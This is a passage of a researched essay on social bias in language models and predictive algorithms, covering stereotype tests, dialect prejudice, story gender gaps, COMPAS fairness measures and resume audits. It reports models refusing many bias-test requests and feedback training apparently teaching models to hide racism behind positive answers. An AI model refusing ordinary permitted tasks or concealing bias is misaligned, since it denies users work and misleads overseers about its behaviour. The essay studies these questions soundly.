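Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current ratings reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work. Raters may notice racial and religious stereotypes more quickly. However, developers build reward models on top of existing language models. The link between a high ranking and resistance to racial stereotypes disappeared among reward models built on the same family of language models, so some of the resistance may come from the underlying language model rather than the ratings.

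A second test compared sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a technician. ArmoRM-8B, which had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, showed almost no preference here. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%. Adding an instruction to complete the text reduced Skywork-8B's figure to 61%. A developer could therefore judge the same model biased or unbiased depending on the test and the wording of the prompt.

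Avoiding stereotypes can also make answers worse. When the five models chose between a stereotyped sentence that fitted the context and an irrelevant one, four of them preferred the stereotyped sentence in 87 to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. It behaved like the others when explicitly instructed to continue the text, so this failure may be easy to prevent.

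The doubts about StereoSet's quality make the exact percentages uncertain. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also did not train any language models with these reward models. Their results show which behavior the training would reward, and the penalty β would affect how much of that behavior reached users.

### Magnifying and undoing a preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three open language models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on opinions rather than stereotypes. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with more and less education. From these they built 11 sets of training examples, in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

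The researchers measured how often a model's answers matched each group's majority:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Suppose 70% of the training answers come from group 1 and the trained model's agreement with group 1 is 85%. The model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

All the training methods amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. The effect remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities, so it did not come only from always picking the likeliest answer. The amplification was strongest when the last stage was imitation of sample answers or training on pairs of better and worse answers. It was weakest when the last stage was trial and error, in which a model produces several answers and the training reinforces those with above-average rewards. Models that reasoned before answering stayed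 close to the mix of opinions in their training data. On questions not covered in training, opinions shifted in the same direction but by less.

The researchers then tried to undo the preferences. A second round of imitation, on a roughly balanced set of answers, brought all 11 versions of one model back to an even split. Training on a balanced set of pairs left the versions' preferences nearly unchanged, because the tuning formula gives equal scores to answers that win equally often. To restore balance, the researchers needed a clear majority of pairs that favoured the opposing group. With some sequences of methods that included trial and error, no mix of opinions could restore it.

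Even after training successfully reversed a model's political preference, the earlier preference could be recovered. Some versions had learned Republican answers and then Democratic ones. When the researchers partly undid the last stage of training, 59% of these versions' Democratic answers flipped to Republican, compared with 1% for versions that had leaned Democratic throughout. Partly undoing a stage of training should cause some reversion. But the two kinds of model had given similar answers beforehand, so testing their answers alone would not have distinguished them.

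Preferences also spread between models. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers. When Liu and colleagues did this with answers to mathematics problems and other questions that did not ask for opinions, the small models still moved towards the larger model's views.

None of this consistently changed the models' scores on three tests of social bias. The experiment is good evidence that post-training can magnify a majority's preference and make it hard to remove, but stereotypes may respond differently.

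### Explicit and implicit bias

In psychology, explicit bias is what people report when asked, while implicit bias, according to *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), works automatically and unconsciously. For language models, the distinction describes the kind of test, so using it doesn't require assuming that a model has an unconscious. Researchers test for explicit bias by naming a group and asking the model about it, and for implicit bias by only hinting at the group or giving the model some other task, such as sorting words.

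*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that feedback can hide a bias. The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. Their material included 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and its pair begins "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked 12 models, including GPT-4, what the writer of each text was like.

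The models linked African American English with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant". These associations were more negative than any Americans had reported about African Americans in a series of studies going back to 1933. When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant" and "passionate".

Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a single text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but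 they don't predict real verdicts because no court decides cases this way.

To see what feedback had done, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| African American English only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

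The small improvement in the second row could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback teaches models to conceal racism. The figures fit that conclusion, though the gap widened because the explicit answers improved, not because the implicit ones got worse. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them. A likely explanation for the wider gap is that raters and filters target open racism, and raters have no reason to check how a model reacts to dialect.

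GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later studies still find differences by dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) extended the test by having models rate matched tweets on a scale, either separately or together. The bias was stronger when a model rated both versions together. This could matter in hiring, where a model might compare applicants directly.

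In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) studied a different disadvantage, which is that speakers may receive worse answers. Models as recent as GPT-5.5 reasoned less accurately when a problem was in African American English. In nine smaller open models, accuracy fell by about 3.1 percentage points, more than when Yang translated the problems or added typing errors.

Reward models could contribute to such gaps. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found them biased against African American Language, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the average loss of accuracy in that study at 4%. The bias was less uniform in Yang's results, where eight of ten reward models scored the same problem and answer differently depending on the dialect. On average they favoured standard English for problems about algorithms but African American English for logic and planning. In one case, further training didn't remove the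 bias but replaced a preference for standard English with a smaller one for African American English. All these effects were small.

### Does longer reasoning reveal bias?

Some tests of implicit bias in language models imitate the Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task from psychology. One of them asks a model to assign words to names. Suppose a model gives seven of eight career words to Ben and six of eight home words to Julia. Its score is

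7/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.625

where 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype and 0 means no overall pattern. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found positive average scores in all ten models they tested, with the highest, 0.61, for race. Models with stronger associations also made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks, which suggests that the scores measure something of practical importance.

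Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and it is unclear whether this reduces bias. Jia and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a reduction, but only in some cases.

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured how much a model reasoned instead of looking at its answers. For example, they told a model to sort men under "career" and women under "family", and then asked where "Steve" belonged. In the other condition, they reversed the rule. They used the number of reasoning tokens as the equivalent of a person's reaction time. In one example, the model used 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

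They ran ten such tests on five models. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B) used more tokens for counter-stereotypical pairings in most of the tests. For o3-mini, the average difference was 53%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for the stereotyped pairings in all six tests about race and gender.

These token counts are a doubtful measure of social bias. All five models also needed more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, and preferring flowers to insects is not a social bias. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It found that, on many kinds of problem, models reason at excessive length when their first guess conflicts with their later reasoning. An instruction to put Steve under "family" could create the same sort of conflict. The extra tokens would then show that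 a model still associates men with careers after post-training, but not that it treats anyone worse.

Claude's results add a further difficulty, since extra tokens could also come from caution. In its reasoning, Claude often discussed whether the task was about bias, and Lee and Lai think safety training probably explains why its pattern was reversed, with fewer tokens in the counter-stereotypical condition. But Claude mentioned the Implicit Association Test more often in that condition, so caution doesn't fully explain the pattern.

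The models' refusals are easier to interpret because a user would notice them. Nearly all occurred in the tests about race. Claude refused 21% of all requests, and 84% of its refusals were of stereotyped pairings. o3-mini refused only 6%, but 85% of its refusals were of counter-stereotypical pairings, meaning it was more likely to refuse when told to pair African American names with pleasant words and European American names with unpleasant ones. Both models date from early 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

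### Animal stories with almost no female characters

Correcting one bias might create another. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) propose this in *Neutrality Bites* to explain a gap in stories about talking animals. They chose animals because they expected developers to have paid less attention to animals than to nurses or doctors.

The researchers asked six models to complete a story in up to three sentences. Each story began with a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit saying "I must go to the river" (or to a farm, kitchen or store). Each model received every combination of animal and place 50 times at each of two or three levels of randomness, which produced 23,800 stories. Software then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own in a check of 200 stories.

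In an earlier survey, the news site The Pudding and Melanie Walsh, one of the researchers, gave 1,327 people almost the same task, but only with the river.

| | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
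| Mistral Medium | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| All six models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a female animal, and 9,673 had a male one. Most of the female animals were cats, and 8 of the 3,400 bears were female. In the river stories, which allow the fairest comparison, people wrote about female animals nearly five times as often as the models did. They also wrote about male animals somewhat more often, because the models used so many neutral descriptions. The people were readers of The Pudding who chose to take part, so other groups might answer differently.

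Animals in children's books are also mostly male, but less uniformly so. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh's earlier analysis of 300 popular books found that most of the 13 most common animals were usually male. Frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. In the survey, people made every animal male more often than female.

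Walsh told UW News that the researchers' hypothesis is that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias, and have thereby "basically erased female animal characters". The researchers could not test this because most of the models are proprietary. One finding in its favour is that the models were most often neutral about birds and cats, two animals that tend to be female in children's books.

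Other findings count against this explanation. English speakers ordinarily call an animal "it", and nearly half the people in the survey avoided gender too, so neutral stories need not result from a correction. If training simply rewarded neutral wording, the tuning formula implies that male and female characters would become rarer in the same proportion. The survey had about three male animals for every female one. Tripling the weight of neutral stories would raise their share from 47% to about 72% but leave that ratio unchanged, whereas the models' river stories had eleven males for every female. The most neutral model, OLMo 3, also had more female characters than GPT-5.1, one of the least neutral.

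A correction could still have worked unevenly, for example by discouraging "she" more than "he". The models might also have produced few female animals before post-training, or post-training might have magnified a preference for male ones. Researchers could find out by giving the same prompts to an open model before and after post-training.

Finkley and colleagues want developers to aim for a more equal spread of genders across stories, instead of leaving gender out. Developers would have to score sets of stories together to train for this, because a single story can't show the spread.

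### Stereotypes in ten languages

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked for such patterns across about 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three AI models then extracted the character's other traits from the finished story. The researchers compared how common a trait was with and without the specified fact:

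lift = P(trait | specified fact) / P(trait)

If 4% of all characters worked in finance but 10% of the Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580. They asked 247 people in Britain to rate whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

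All 23 models produced harmful associations in their stories, from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance, and all of them linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger and more capable models did no better. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of social bias. A model can recognise a stereotype in a test question and still repeat it across hundreds of stories, none of which is offensive by itself.

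About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten prompt languages. In English, for example, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Feedback on a model's English answers may therefore not correct stereotypes that appear only in Hindi or Dutch. The British raters, about 90% of whom were white, may also have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

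In one test, prompts that told models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but prompts that asked for diverse and inclusive characters did not. Rules applied during training might work differently.

Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the 23 models to rate how harmful the same associations were. The models' ratings broadly agreed with people's, with a correlation of 0.62. But the models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful. Education and income were also among the topics where the models produced the most harmful associations. An AI grader with the same tendencies would be less likely than people to object to stereotypes about education and income, even though models produce many of them.

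## When a difference between groups counts as bias

A difference in how a system treats two groups is a social bias only if it is unfair. People who defend such a difference usually say it reflects a real difference between the groups. They argue that if members of one group repay fewer loans or commit more crimes, a system that predicts this is accurate, not unfair, and people who dislike the prediction should change the conditions behind it instead of the system.

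The argument has some force. An insurer that expects eighty-year-olds to need more hospital care than twenty-year-olds isn't prejudiced against the old. But a prediction can match recorded data that misrepresent reality, and even an accurate prediction can be used for an unjust purpose.

### Accurate about what?

The maker of COMPAS intends the software's main score to predict a defendant's risk of committing a new offence within two years. Nobody has a record of every offence, so ProPublica's journalists counted new arrests when they checked the scores in 2016. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures for 2015, when American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The data may therefore count many people who reoffended as people who did not. If the police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group, correct predictions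 of arrests can be wrong about who is more dangerous, as in the example of the two police districts. Checking the scores against more arrest records won't expose the error, because those records contain it too.

In *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides about the hospital study he co-wrote, Mullainathan describes the same weakness in software that was accurate about patients' spending but not about who was ill.

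Whether it is just to act on a prediction is a separate question. A high score can lead to a nurse's help for a patient or jail for a defendant. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial difference in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people before trial for crimes they might commit. People have long disputed whether a state may do that to anyone, and accurate predictions can't settle the dispute.

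So accuracy is a defence against a charge of bias only if the data represent the world fairly and the system is used for a just purpose. Even so, a gap in results between groups proves little until someone has said which kind of equality fairness requires.

### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness for software that flags some people as likely to reoffend, default or succeed. Most belong to one of three families.

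Statistical parity, or equal selection rates, means that the software flags the same share of each group. Chouldechova considers this suitable for hiring or university admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. If two groups really behave differently, even perfect predictions would fail the test.

Under equal error rates, the software makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the software flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it doesn't flag. The idea is that people with the same outcome should be equally likely to get the same prediction, whatever their group.

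Calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. If 60% of the black defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, so should 60% of the white defendants with a score of 7. A stricter version also requires the score to equal the probability, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 reoffend. For a system that only flags people, the equivalent requirement is predictive parity, which means that the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, called the positive predictive value, is the same in every group.

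### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). It treated every score above 4, which COMPAS's developer labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending. The percentages below come from ProPublica's counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

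| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Medium or high score | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score (positive predictive value) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

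ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its error rates differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low score.

The company, then called Northpointe and now equivant, relied on the last row, where the two groups are close. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant says the scores are "equally accurate for blacks and whites". Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) defended COMPAS as calibrated in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, since black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at about the same rate.

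ProPublica and Northpointe grouped the same defendants differently. ProPublica asked how many of the people with no new arrest COMPAS had flagged, which matters most to a defendant who is not going to reoffend. Northpointe asked how many of the people COMPAS had flagged had a new arrest, which matters most to a judge who has only the score to go on.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in processing dates, which raised the overall reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects the first and last rows of the table but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica criticized. Differences in age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge explain only part of the gap between black and white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating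 were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for those factors.

She also worked out what such a gap could mean in court. If a rule sent everyone above the cut-off to jail for twelve months and everyone else home, black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend on average about 2.6 more months in jail than white defendants who would not have reoffended ((0.448 − 0.235) × 12).

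### Why the measures conflict

A natural response is to ask the company to satisfy both sides. Chouldechova showed that it usually can't, and the proof needs only some counting. Four quantities describe how a flag performs in a group of *N* people:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group that has the outcome, such as reoffending.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those people whom the software flags. It equals one minus the false negative rate.
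- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the software flags.

In the group, *pN* people have the outcome, and the software correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every PPV correct flags there are (1 − PPV) wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives

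FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the following example, each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.7.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a flag | 350 | 210 |
| Have a flag | 500 | 300 |
| Have a flag but do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
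| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the software flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet group A members who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B. To lower group A's false positive rate to 12.9% without changing the PPV, the software would have to flag only 30% of group A's reoffenders. Chouldechova found much the same for COMPAS, which would have had to miss about 70% of black reoffenders. In some cases she would prefer to let the PPV differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

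The formula also shows that most of the COMPAS gap follows from the difference in base rates. With the same PPV and TPR for white defendants as for black defendants, COMPAS would have had a false positive rate of 27.5% for white defendants instead of 23.5%. The rate for black defendants was 44.8%, so the gap would have narrowed only from 21.3 to 17.3 percentage points.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the software never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, no score can meet all three of these conditions: it is calibrated within each group, reoffenders get the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders do too. Even approximate versions of the three conditions can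 be met together only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

The proof applies to human predictions as well as to software, but it takes the base rates as given. The 51.4% and 39.4% are arrest rates. If policing accounts for part of the difference between them, the true rates of reoffending are closer together, and the conflict between the measures is less severe than it appears in the arrest data.

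### Does fairness require any of these measures?

Some writers conclude that every predictive system must be unfair in some way. Others doubt that all the measures matter. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hedden (2021) examines eleven measures in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* and concludes that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration.

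His argument is a single counterexample. Each person receives a coin at random, and each coin has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coins will land heads, so it reads the label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could make better predictions. Hedden then supposes that the coins fall out as follows and land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

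| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm fails every measure except calibration, although the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fifty-fifty and so harder to predict. Hedden thinks nobody in room B has been treated unfairly. If he is right, unequal error rates can't be unfair in themselves.

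He allows that unequal error rates may still be evidence of unfairness, for example if they lead an investigator to a proxy for race, and that calibration may not be enough to make an algorithm fair. When a fair prediction leads to unjust results, he suggests that the remedy may be to change something other than the prediction. He compares this to a city that charges drivers for using busy roads. If the charge falls too heavily on the poor, the city could keep it and cut their taxes.

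Critics object that race is not like a room. Hedden grants that rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence how coins land, whereas race can affect where people live, whom they know and how often the police stop them. The COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race, but it covers earlier arrests, housing, employment and friends with criminal records. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply Hertweck wrote with three colleagues, in which they argue that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness rules. Unlike a coin's label, which describes that coin, a risk score describes what happened to other people who gave similar answers, and a defendant may reasonably ask why those people's behaviour should count against him.

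Calibration, the one measure Hedden keeps, is also disputed. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration is unfair bias, and he finds it difficult to see why algorithms should be different. Calibration can also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a bank judges borrowers only by district. In the north 10% default and in the south 20% do, and within each district groups A and B default equally often. The scores are calibrated for both groups. But if most members of group B live in the south and the bank lends only in the north, it turns away many reliable borrowers in group B whom it could have identified by checking their incomes. Sharad Goel, a computational social scientist, writes in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that calibration is desirable but offers little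 guarantee of equitable decisions, and that enforcing equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates alone don't prove bias. It doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased, because everyone knows why the errors differ in the coin case, while people disagree about why they differ in Broward County. Narayanan's position seems the most workable. He treats all such measures as diagnostics that can alert someone to a problem in the wider system but should never become goals in themselves. For instance, comparing the health of patients with equal scores revealed that the hospital software was designed to predict the wrong thing.

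### Biased compared with whom?

A court that stops using biased software goes back to judges, who also make mistakes and may also treat groups differently. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with American judges who decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at home.

The comparison is hard because if the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done. The researchers relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 90 and pick the ten riskiest to jail. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so the researchers know how they behaved and can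 compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. This is strong evidence that judges' predictions could be improved, but the simulation assumed that the algorithm's choices took effect. Kleinberg and colleagues also acknowledge that judges may care about things the algorithm was not predicting.

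Other software may do worse. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. And courts normally give scores to judges instead of letting software decide. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, some with a risk score and some without:

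| Chance of a jail sentence | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent defendants | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor defendants | 45.8% | 61.2% |

The judges were harsher on the affluent without the scores and harsher on the poor with them. Comparing the judges with the software would not have shown this, so the relevant test is to compare people's decisions with and without the software. The same applies to recruiters, who may follow biased advice.

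### Are biased algorithms easier to fix?

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) draws on two studies he helped carry out. For the first, published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with invented résumés, half under distinctively black names. They spent months faxing applications and set up voicemail numbers for employers' replies. Applicants with white names received 50% more callbacks. The result was an average, so it didn't show which firms were at fault, and Mullainathan knew of no good way to correct them. He writes that training against implicit bias has a modest effect at best.

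In the other, the hospital study, the researchers found the fault by analysing records and then corrected it. They offered health systems free help building a replacement, and many accepted. Mullainathan compares the two cases to a camera that photographs dark skin badly and a photographer who doesn't notice dark-skinned people, of which the camera is easier to fix.

He concluded that algorithms can reduce discrimination given "proper regulation", which he said did not exist. People who repeat the title tend to omit this condition. He wanted companies to store the data used to build and test their software, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it. Without such access, an algorithm may be harder to investigate than a recruiter.

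Narayanan agrees that companies and governments have usually been willing to fix a clearly discriminatory algorithm, but he finds few cases that simple, and thinks none would have ended well without public scrutiny or legal pressure. His main criticism is that a tool can be fixed for bias and still not work. Software that scored everyone at random would treat all groups equally and still be useless. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether it can pick good employees. When journalists tested Retorio, a product that rates job applicants from videos, the same person's score rose sharply after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Narayanan adds that such tools are most common in hiring for shops and call centres, so they mainly burden people with low incomes. Comparing groups within a single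 system would not reveal this.

These objections limit Mullainathan's argument but don't refute it. An algorithm's bias is easier to correct when outsiders can examine the algorithm, when they agree on what it should predict, and when its owner has a reason to change it. All three were true of the hospital software. In the COMPAS dispute, people couldn't agree on which numbers to correct.

### Why résumé audits disagree

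Audits that change only the name on a résumé avoid much of that dispute, because a difference in base rates cannot explain a gap between candidates with identical qualifications. Researchers who have applied Bertrand and Mullainathan's method to AI systems have still reached opposite conclusions.

The best-known result is that AI favours white-associated names 85% of the time. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe the 2024 study it comes from in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. They put names typical of black women, black men, white women or white men on 554 résumés and compared these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They used three embedding models, which represent whole documents the way word embeddings represent words. They ranked the résumés by how close they were to the job description and selected the top 10%.

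White-associated names did better in 85.1% of the race tests and black-associated names in 8.6%. In the gender tests, men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Names typical of black men never did better than those typical of white men.

The 85% is a share of statistical tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, and doesn't measure the size of the gap. If a model selected 10.5% of the résumés with white names and 9.5% of those with black names in every occupation, a large enough study would find white names favoured in 100% of its tests. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which re-analyses the data, also notes that the published results are averages over many job descriptions, and tries to show how severe the consequences are.

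Some of the preference for white names could also be a preference for familiar ones. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the black men's names. But familiarity can't explain all the results. The black women's names were about as rare as the black men's, yet they were preferred in 67% of the tests between the two, compared with 15% for the men's, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024).

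Most audits of chat models have found something else. In a 2025 study of 22 models and 70 professions, David Rozado found that nearly all the models preferred women, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 chat models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically black or typically white name. The models saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of the models, with positive numbers where the model favoured white applicants or men and negative numbers where it favoured black applicants or women.

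| Model | White minus black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer to both applicants in 94% of the pairs. It chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the black applicant in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is the 2.12-point gap. That is slightly more than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with human recruiters at 108 big American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured black applicants, though two of those results are weak given the number of tests, and four showed no clear gap. The largest racial gap was 3.01 points in favour of black applicants, from a small Llama model, and the largest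 gender gap was 5.80 points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues think that post-training first overcorrected the bias in the training text and then moved closer to neutrality. This would also help explain why the embedding models behaved differently, since developers train them to match documents rather than to give answers that raters approve of. But the researchers didn't compare any model before and after post-training, and they included only one model from 2023. A name is also an obvious sign of race, so the models that described African Americans favorably when asked about them, but rated speakers of African American English harshly, might well pass an audit that varies only names.

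Preferring black or female applicants when résumés are identical is a bias by the same standard as the reverse, because a name is no better a reason for one preference than for the other. An employer might defend the preference as a remedy for past discrimination, but the employer would have to adopt and justify that policy, and nobody had asked the models to apply it.

The newest audit suggests that the direction of the difference can also depend on the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (September 2026) tested six models that anyone can download. The models gave women lower scores when an advertisement stressed assertive qualities, and wording that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-white candidates much more. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete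 separation), the effect was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-white candidates. However, the researchers stated each candidate's gender and race outright, and removing parts of the description showed that these labels, which few real résumés contain, were the main cause.

Comparing two groups only with each other can miss an effect that applies to both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé with no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether the name was male or female and whether it was typically black, Hispanic or white. One Claude model gave a well-qualified applicant a higher score when the résumé had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. An audit that only subtracted one group's score from another's could have found no bias in either model, even though adding a name, which has no bearing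 on the job, changed the scores from both.

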